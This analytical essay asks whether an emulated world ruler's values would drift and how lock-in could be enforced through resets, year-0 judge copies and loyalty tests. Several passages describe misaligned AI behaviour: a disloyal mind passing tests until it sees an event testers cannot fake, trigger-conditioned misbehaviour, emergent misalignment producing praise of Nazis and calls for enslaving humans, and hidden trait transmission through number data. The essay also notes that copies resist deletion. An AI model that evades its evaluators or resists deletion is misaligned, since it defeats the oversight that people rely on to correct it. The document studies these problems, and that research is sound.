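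Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script would have produced much the same video, by making the fly groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* says that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through that body. In September people used the male fly map to make virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) checked the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most did not show a full loop from sensing to moving.

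*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test. The researchers built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and left every setting at its published value. Fixed rules connected smells and looming objects to the sensory neurons, and the leg neurons to the legs. The virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources in nine arenas full of obstacles. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type of connections at each neuron, it reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. The fly's success therefore depended on both the measured wiring and the feedback from its senses.

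The same experiments found errors. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the neuron it controls, because that link is partly electrical and the map records only chemical synapses. The link worked once the researchers added the electrical part by hand. Software had also misidentified the chemical released by a pair of large cells, so they excited the fly's centre for learning about smells instead of inhibiting it. The fly still found nearly all the odours despite this mistake. An uploaded president might likewise give speeches and win at chess even though the cells that used to restrain his temper now provoked it.

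No project has shown that an emulation keeps the memories, personality or values of the individual it came from. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude personality from their review. Carboncopies says a true upload would probably have to carry an individual's specific memories. A first test might be to teach a living fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and see whether the emulation also avoids the smell. Minnick's virtual fly avoided a smell, but it learned to do so inside the computer.

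Even a successful memory test would be weak evidence that a copy had kept the ruler's values. A president's copy might remember every detail of his daughter's wedding but no longer care what happened to her.

### The same person or the same values

Philosophers disagree about whether a copy would be the same person as the president. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

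Citizens are affected by what their uploaded president wants, whether or not he is the same person who was scanned. If the president dies in the scanner and a stranger wakes up with exactly his wants, they will live under the same policies as before. If he survives but loses all attachment to his country, the policies will change. A ruler's beliefs about identity matter to citizens only through his actions. A ruler who expects the scanner to kill him will refuse to be scanned, and a copy who thinks deletion is death will resist being deleted.

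### What a scan or a missing body could change

A connectome shows how many contacts two neurons share but not how strongly a signal passes between them. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, the 2024 fly model sets the strength of each connection by the number of contacts and gives every neuron the same firing threshold. Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment shows why strength matters. They weakened certain synapses while the fly searched for food, and it turned away from an odour it had previously approached, even though the same neurons were still connected.

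Liking an odour is very different from loving a country, but if human preferences also depend on the strengths of connections, engineers could reproduce every connection in the president's brain, get some strengths wrong, and reverse some of his preferences. The risk may be greater for people than for flies. Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike and that wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex.

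Engineers would probably fill the gaps in the president's scan with typical measurements from other brains. This might make the copy more ordinary than the president, which would be welcome if he had been unusually vindictive. It might also make the copy erratic, because a setting that suits most brains might not suit his. Either change would happen before the copy started running. The copy would remember how the president used to feel, but might attribute any difference to the shock of waking up as software.

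A brain also responds to the body around it. Eon Systems says that factors such as hunger, arousal and mating state change how a fly reacts to the same event, and that its model mostly lacks them. An emulated president without simulated hormones or a simulated stomach might lose interest in food, sex and comfort, or keep wanting them with no way to be satisfied. If he ordered a full virtual body, somebody would have to choose how much testosterone it produced. In Bendahan's experiment, the most corrupt leaders had both great power and high testosterone.

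### A hundred thousand years in a century

An emulation's experience is its speed multiplied by the time that passes outside. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, 100 calendar years contain

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 years

of experience. That is about twenty times as long as people have been writing.

| Speed compared with a human | Experience in 100 calendar years | How long a one-minute wait feels |
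|---|---|---|
| 1/120 (the Fudan simulation) | 10 months | half a second |
| 1 | 100 years | 1 minute |
| 100 | 10,000 years | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100,000 years | 16 hours 40 minutes |

The Fudan team would have to run its model 120,000 times faster to reach the speed in the bottom row, and a faithful emulation would need far more detail than that model had.

If drift depends on experience, the changes in the earlier examples would happen sooner in a fast emulation. The ruler whose government became worth less than an AI's after 634 years would reach that point in less than eight months. In the earlier random walk, the president's values would typically move 316*s* in a calendar century instead of 10*s*, where *s* is a typical year's change. With the 1% yearly pull, they would come close to their limit of 7*s* within about two calendar months, but running faster would not take them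 past it. So whether such a pull exists matters much more for a fast emulation than for a man who only stops ageing.

Speed would also change who the president spends his time with. He would live 83 years between monthly cabinet meetings, and a minister's one-minute pause would last most of a day for him. He would spend nearly all his life among other emulations, many of whom he had chosen or made. Human friends who might have objected to changes in him would hardly have time to notice them.

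He could avoid this by running at human speed and leaving the fast work to others. He would then depend on advisers who had each done decades of thinking since he last spoke to them, and he could do little to check their conclusions.

### Minds that grow less flexible

An emulation might stop changing long before it had lived 100,000 years. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that minds lose flexibility as they gain experience, even when nothing wears out physically. Older people know more but usually find it harder to learn new things. Large computer programs also become harder to change as programmers adapt them to particular uses. He expects old emulations to become less productive than younger ones with up-to-date training. The old ones would retire, often running at a slower speed, and employers would replace them with new copies of younger minds.

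If values become less flexible in the same way, nearly all the president's drift would happen in his first few centuries of experience, and the figure of 100,000 years would greatly exaggerate the danger. But Hanson's argument is mainly about skill at work, and a surgeon who is too old to learn a new technique can still lose his religious faith. Some of the decline in old people also comes from ageing cells, which programmers needn't copy. The personality studies found that people's rankings were about as stable between 50 and 70 as they ever become. This fits Hanson's account, but the studies cover a tiny part of the time in question.

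A ruler whose mind had become rigid might also want to reverse the change. After a few centuries, he might no longer be able to follow what his scientists told him. He could go back to a younger saved copy, which would undo any drift since it was saved, or he could have engineers make his mind flexible again, which would let his values start changing again.

### Editing by trial and error

Shulman describes how emulations could improve themselves by experiment. Programmers could alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes, try each alteration on a separate copy and delete the failures. He expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make it more productive. The best performer would become the starting point for the next round.

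This procedure selects for whatever the tests measure. If the president always adopted the cleverest version of himself without checking what it wanted, his values would change at random with every round. Shulman thinks competition could force emulations to accept even changes that carried a high risk of insanity or altered values, because any that refused would fall behind. A world ruler without rivals could refuse such changes. He could also run two copies of himself that differed only in a single edit and compare how they treated people, which would test the edit far more precisely than the president's trial of an upgrade on a hundred officers.

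### Why copies can fight

The edited copy might object to being deleted after the test, and two unedited copies could also come into conflict. If the president duplicated himself so that one of him could govern each hemisphere, both would wake up thinking "I want to rule the world." But "I" would now refer to two people, and only one could have what he wants. If the president had cared only about his country's greatness, his copies would be working for the same result. A person who wants power, comfort or survival for himself creates a rival each time he copies himself, even though nobody's values have drifted.

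Shulman illustrates the difference with a nuclear war in which one country can destroy another by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own inhabitants. People who care about themselves would see this as a 90% chance of death, while copies who care only about their shared cause would see it as a temporary loss of staff, because they can replace the dead once they have new hardware. He also observes that someone who cares equally about his two future copies would want each to care about the other as much as about itself. The president therefore has a reason to edit out his selfishness before he duplicates himself.

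If he doesn't, he could end up with something like the Politburo of Stalins in Forethought's scenario, where every member would know how Stalin treated people who might replace him. The copies would also become less alike. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos to make even accurate emulations of the same brain behave differently, and having different jobs would add to this. Power might then pass to whichever copy was most willing to attack the others, so the world could end up with a more ruthless ruler even though no single copy had changed much.

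### Shulman's loyal copies and Hanson's reply

Shulman's 2010 proposal avoids both conflict and drift among copies. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member will sacrifice itself for the group's aims. To build one, an organisation saves a snapshot of an emulation and studies its loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. It then runs as many copies as it needs. It deletes each copy after a short period of work, before experience can change what the copy wants, and starts a fresh one from the same file.

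Regularly replacing a running copy of a ruler with a fresh one can greatly reduce value drift. If values follow a random walk, a copy that runs for one month drifts only about 1/77 as far as one that runs for 500 years, and the next copy starts with no drift.

Members have to accept deletion, and Shulman thinks some people already could. One person might regard losing a day's memories as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, and another might be willing to die for a cause if copies survived to carry it on. A man who seized the world for his own glory is a poor candidate and would do better to copy a devoted follower. He could then staff his army and police with billions of guards with the same known loyalties. Shulman says there could be one for every other resident. He thinks such a force could protect a liberal constitution just as well as a permanent tyranny, and that teams of copies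 from rival countries could inspect each other's territory to enforce treaties.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that sharing values on this scale would cost more and achieve less than Shulman supposed. Values are closely shared within one brain or a small team, but much less within a nation. He doubts that a large mind keeps its values in a separate part that someone could copy unchanged while the rest adapts to a new job. Copies who did different work would each learn useful things that may be impossible to merge into one mind, so an organisation that kept returning to a single saved version would innovate slowly. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepts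 that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but sees no reason for this to spread across a whole civilisation.

Much of his reply depends on competition, which would put a slow or inflexible superorganism at a disadvantage. A president who already controls everything can tolerate some waste. He doesn't need his guards to invent anything, and a guard who loses each month's memories may still guard a door well.

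Hanson's point about learning is harder for the president to get around in the most important jobs. A general or a scientific adviser who returns to the same saved state every month can never learn anything that takes longer than a month. He could leave written notes, but notes good enough to pass on everything he had come to understand might also pass on the changes of heart that deletion was supposed to prevent. The president's own job also depends on accumulated experience, so he would face the same choice if he considered resetting himself.

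## Proposals for keeping a ruler's values fixed, and related tests on AI models

A ruler could keep running and save an old copy of himself to check his decisions, instead of resetting himself. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman propose this in detail in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They think that once AI systems can do every task as well as a person, a government that dominated the world could follow one set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If they are right, the president could stop his values from drifting. They discuss what is possible, not what is likely, and they have institutions in mind, but most of their steps would also suit one man who wants the world to run for ever on the wishes he had in year 0.

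### Storing a mind without errors

The president first has to record his values in enough detail to cover problems that nobody has thought of yet. A written constitution would be too short for that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that we can't tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about new technologies, because they recorded too little of their views. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be an emulation of the president, or an AI system that had spent years asking him about difficult cases.

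He then has to keep the file intact. Computers store data as bits, each 0 or 1, and a fault occasionally flips one. Error correction deals with this by storing extra data. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of every bit, uses the majority value, and regularly repairs any copy that disagrees. If each copy has a small probability *p* of flipping on a given day, the majority of three copies will be wrong with a probability of about 3*p*², and the majority of five with a probability of about 10*p*³.

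Suppose the president's emulation takes up a petabyte (8 million billion bits), *p* is one in ten billion, and repairs happen every night. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly extra copies help.

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in 500 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 146 billion |
| 3 | about 44 |
| 5 | about 0.000000015 |

With seven copies, the chance of an error in a billion years would be about one in 100 billion. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A fire would destroy every copy in the building, so the president would also keep copies in many places and replace any he lost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call this part of their argument solid.

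### Changes that are not errors

Error correction makes a computer run a program exactly as written, but it can't prevent changes that the program itself produces. Suppose the emulated president reads a prisoner's diary, and the computer simulates his brain's response without error. If the diary would have made the living man more merciful, it makes the emulation more merciful too. Every later backup will contain his new values, and error correction will protect them as well as it protected the old ones.

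A ruler can't keep his values fixed by refusing to learn, because he has a changing world to govern. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new arguments or information among the things that change human values. Programmers could leave hunger and ageing out of an emulation, and few people would dare put pressure on a dictator, but he would still come across new facts. An AI system might store its goals in a separate part that learning doesn't change, but an emulation's values would be mixed with its habits of thought, as they are in a human brain.

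Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that engineers could control the goals of a newly designed AI system better than those of an emulation, partly because humans drift in so many unnecessary ways. The president might therefore have to choose between staying in power as an emulation and handing power to an AI system that is more likely to keep his values.

### A judge from year 0

Their proposal is meant to keep the government's values fixed even if individual minds drift. Suppose that in year 300 the president, whose mind has been running since the takeover, wants to end his family's right to rule. His machines start a fresh copy of the year-0 file, explain the situation to it and ask it to decide. They carry out its decision and delete the copy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares a similar arrangement to bringing back the ghosts of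 James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

The copy has missed 300 years of history, so someone has to brief it, and the briefing might slant its judgment or change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting many copies, giving them the facts in different ways, and letting them discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. A majority vote would correct most random errors. If each of eleven copies independently had a 10% chance of being misled, a majority would be wrong in only about one in 3,400 cases. But if one argument in the briefing would mislead any copy that heard it, a vote among eleven copies would be no safer than relying on one.

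For routine work, the machines could reset each mind to a tested state as often as the job allowed. In jobs that need long experience, supervisors would know less than the workers they oversee. A scientist might study a subject for years while copies who had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each new design. The supervisors couldn't judge every decision, but they could block a disastrous one. This partly answers Hanson's point that workers who keep returning to a saved state can't learn much. The scientist's values could still drift while he worked, however.

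The machines would also test minds for loyalty. To show how much testers could learn about a digital human, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine thousands of conversations with copies of the same person. Some copies would be under stress or on drugs, and others would spend years in an artificial environment, while a program monitored their brain activity for signs of lying. They admit that using such methods on human minds would raise severe ethical problems, though these might not stop a tyrant.

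A disloyal mind could still pass by behaving well until it saw something the testers can't fake, such as the factors of a particular huge number. Testers who can't factorise the number can't stage that event, but the mind could check the factors instantly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having supervisors watch more closely whenever such an unprecedented event occurs, and trying to read the mind's intentions directly from its inner workings. They think sufficiently readable AI is more likely than not to be possible eventually.

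### Three signs of drift

All these checks require some way to tell drift from a sensible response to new information. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons to suspect that a better-informed version of a mind has drifted:

1. Its wishes contradict something the original said so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
2. A less-informed copy, after hearing a short and faithful summary of what the later version wants or how it reasons, is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
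3. Its verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The second sign is hard to use with summaries, because a good decision can sound terrible when summarized. For example, "He cut open a child" can accurately describe an operation that saved the child's life. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore want either a strict definition of a faithful summary or a copy that objects only when it is very sure.

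Even with that precaution, the president could mistake reflective change for drift. A year-0 copy that hears only a summary may reject a change in values that it would have accepted after hearing the full argument. The third sign could lead the president to make the opposite mistake. If every copy concludes that only national greatness matters, however its makers briefed it, their agreement will look like proof that nothing has gone wrong.

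### Halting philosophy and what it costs

Sometimes the copies will keep disagreeing, or an argument will change every mind that hears it. A government that feared drift enough could then choose a mediocre but safe option and stop thinking about the question. It could also train simple AI systems to recognise the dangerous argument and keep it away from everyone else. At the extreme, it would forbid all reasoning that might change anyone's values, which would end progress in philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even an incoherent set of values could last this way, because no one would examine it. They hope few institutions would do this.

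A government could go further and stop technological and social change too, so that it never had to apply its values to anything new. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. They are less sure about a ruler who wants both fixed values and continued progress. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

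The president could not avoid philosophical questions for long. If he forbade anyone to ask which of his copies should rule, his machines would have no way to determine which one to obey.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks that how much value lock-in would destroy matters more than whether it is feasible. He argued that if the only workable method destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, knowing that would be more important than knowing the method existed. In the earlier example, the world of a ruler who froze his values in year 100 was worth 0.37, compared with 0.1 under a misaligned AI. If the measures that kept his values fixed destroyed 99% of his world's value, it would be worth less than 0.004. Any loss above about 73% would make it worse than the AI's.

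Wei Dai also doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch all the reasoning that might lead a civilisation astray. Suppose a civilisation wants only to produce as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a design that would produce twice as much from the same resources. If the argument is wrong but convinces them because of a flaw that all their minds share, they may fill the universe with something that feels no pleasure. They would then produce none of what they value, even though their values hadn't changed. He added that philosophy is hard to separate from technology, since people often have to answer philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. One person replied that a civilisation could be unreasonably conservative and forbid its AI systems to do anything that looked like ethics, but thought this was a bad idea.

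These drawbacks might not deter the president. If he wants palaces, parades and safety, he can have them in a stagnant world that has lost 99% of its potential, and other people will bear most of the loss. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that a president who wants as much of something as possible would also care a great deal about stability, because nearly all the resources he could use are in space and he would want to be sure they served his purpose.

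### Lasting rule and lasting values

The president doesn't need all these tools when he takes power. He can make more things permanent as his hold on power lengthens. MacAskill suggests that a group might first ensure only that it stays in power, and make particular laws permanent later. He thinks the point of no return could come before the tools for permanent control exist, because a group that is safe for now has time to develop them.

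MacAskill cares more about whether values last than whether a particular ruler does, but some of his mechanisms protect the ruler and not his values. Uploading Stalin, for example, would have kept him in power even if his values changed. Only self-modification fixes the values themselves, and it might come much later. If the president were perfectly secure by year 20 but couldn't edit his motives until year 80, his values would have sixty years to change when no one could remove him.

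MacAskill also predicts that people may fix their own beliefs to please others, for instance by giving themselves an unshakeable horror of views that their community condemns. A dictator's officials could prove their loyalty by making themselves unable to doubt him, and he would then hear even less disagreement than dictators do now. MacAskill thinks a dictator is less likely to reflect on his values, because he never has to face an opposing argument. Less reflection would make his values change less, but it wouldn't stop drift caused by drugs, habit or boredom.

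In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson objects that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. People also change during their lives. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". As in his reply to Shulman, Hanson doubts that AI systems will keep their values separate from everything else. He considers one AI improving fast enough to take over the world the only scenario in MacAskill's book that might produce permanent control, and he is sceptical that it could happen. He expects any power that did dominate Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

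Hanson's examples show that things can last without staying the same, but they are weaker evidence against Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal. A company replaces its staff every few decades, has to keep up with competitors, and can't bring back its founder to settle disputes. Software often rots because programmers keep changing it, or because they change the machines and other programs it depends on, which can make even an unchanged program useless after thirty years.

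A ruler's frozen values could also become useless. His wish to beat rival countries, for example, would have no use once there were none. Hanson's doubt about separate values is more serious, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman share it. They therefore rely on resets and supervisors, and no organisation has had either in the form they describe.

### Goal drift in language models

People can already copy, reset and retrain language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. If these models are minds, they are the only language-using minds for which this is possible. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether four language models would keep to a goal during a long task. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested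 in. It then traded for 30 simulated quarters under pressure from news reports and emails to pursue profit instead, though none of them ordered it to change its goal.

The drift score measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each run departed from one without such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its score was 0.2. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random variations. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make money. Telling the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one removed nearly all the drift.

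Models had more trouble when they had to abandon a temporary goal. Arike and colleagues told them to make money until the fund reached a target, as a step towards their later goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64, and only because it failed to sell its old shares. Models generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones. A ruler who takes emergency powers until the country is safe might likewise stop arresting people but never release those already in prison.

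To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making period with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they instead replaced the models' own past replies with gibberish, drift rose as the gibberish got longer. They concluded that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

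Newer models resist the same pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that every model they tested except GPT-4o mini kept to its profit goal for 30 quarters with almost no drift. They then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 quarters, and showed it the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued it. The researchers ran each test ten times. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

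The president's year-0 copy would be in a similar position when it read the files of his year-300 self. Its own values might be sound, but it would have to judge the latest decision after reading three centuries of earlier ones, each of which made the next look normal. The copies could read a summary instead of the full record, but it would have to be written by someone who had lived through those centuries or learned from someone who had.

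Copying past behaviour can also make a model keep its original goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed their instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude's reasoning version usually switched. Copying past behaviour therefore kept some models on their first goal and drew others away from theirs, depending on what they had been doing.

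### Resets that leave memories behind

Someone who wants to undo drift without losing what he has learned might restore his old values and keep his memories. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried something like this with an AI agent. Its description of itself first told it to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam changed this to say that it was quick and decisive, and let it store memories of users who liked fast, confident answers. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories. Another model rated how decisive the agent was. It scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the change that survived was

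(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment was very small, with five tasks and closely related models as both subject and judge. The agent may also have been doing its job, since its memories recorded that users wanted speed. But a human ruler's memories would raise the same problem. A president who regained his old trust in people, but still remembered forty years of plots against him, might soon lose it again.

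Memories can also affect unrelated decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then set them tasks in which those traits should have made no difference. Across 105 scenarios, the models chose worse settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Neither instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem. However, the memories were about what the user wanted, so applying them too widely is an error about when they are relevant, not a new value.

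### Narrow training with broad effects

A ruler who edits one of his motives would want everything else to stay the same. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and got code with a security flaw, without any warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

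Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responded more to the intention behind the examples than to the code itself. If something similar were true of people, an edit that let the president sign death warrants calmly might also change how he treated his family, depending on how it affected his idea of what kind of man he was.

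Such changes can also be hard to find. Some models behaved badly only when a particular word appeared in the question, and others did so more often when the question looked like their training examples. A loyalty test made up of ordinary questions could miss both kinds of behavior.

Misalignment can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest could make it misaligned too. The president's censors could block a dangerous argument if they recognised it, but looking for arguments would not help them catch number sequences like these.

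Researchers can see some of these changes inside a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) before and after training on a narrow task. The training shifted activations in fairly similar ways on the training examples and unrelated test questions. A model's activations before training also helped predict how its answers to particular questions would score afterwards. If engineers could make similar predictions for an emulation, they might be able to estimate, before making an edit, how far its effects would spread. They would still need to know which shifts mattered. In these experiments, the researchers could check by looking for obviously terrible answers.

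### From language models to rulers

These experiments are weak evidence about human emulations. In the trading tests, the model's goal was a few sentences just typed in, whereas a president's love of his country would have formed over decades. Arike and colleagues point out that they didn't test goals that models had acquired in training. Betley's experiment did change the models themselves, but people don't seem to respond to examples in the same way. Programmers can spend years reading insecure code without starting to praise Nazis. An emulation would also have whatever emotions, bodily needs and fear of death its makers copied from the original. The results don't carry over reliably even from one language model to another, so there is little reason to expect them to hold for a copied human brain.

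The clinical evidence is a better guide to what might happen to the president, since it comes from human brains. The language model experiments are more relevant to the AI systems he would use as judges, supervisors and censors, since those might resemble today's models. If those systems drifted, they could approve changes in him that he would have rejected in year 0, or enforce values he had never held.

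### The moment a ruler chooses to freeze

A president who took power with reliably obedient AI probably has some of these tools already. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that locking in values requires only a fairly easy form of alignment. The AI systems don't have to be more capable than people, they can be slow and expensive because the ruler has no competitors, and their goals only have to be close to his. If he had an army of machines that never disobeyed him, engineers would probably have largely solved this problem. He could copy, test and reset those machines. Doing the same to himself would require brain emulation, and he might have to wait longer for that, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such AI to arrive first.

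Machines that merely obeyed a ruler wouldn't keep his values fixed, because they would follow him when he changed his mind. He would have to bind them to the values he held in year 0, much as Parfit's nobleman bound his wife with a promise. Some past rulers might have been willing to do this. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments meant to last forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and many of the monuments came down.

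Any tool the president uses to fix his values will preserve the ones he has on the day he uses it. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a decent ruler's world is worth 0.5, a cruel ruler's is worth 0.02, and drift eventually brings both to 0.05. Over a very long future, freezing values is then better on average than letting them drift if more than about 6% of the rulers who freeze theirs are decent. If drift led to 0.15 instead, more than 27% would have to be decent. The actual share could be low. MacAskill thinks that people who seize the world are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and a zealot is probably keener to fix his values permanently than a ruler who suspects he might be wrong.

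A ruler could also fix some values and leave others open to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. The president could permanently forbid torture and let his other values change through argument. But he would have to want that when he made the choice, perhaps in his first year, soon after the fighting ended and with his old enemies in his prisons.
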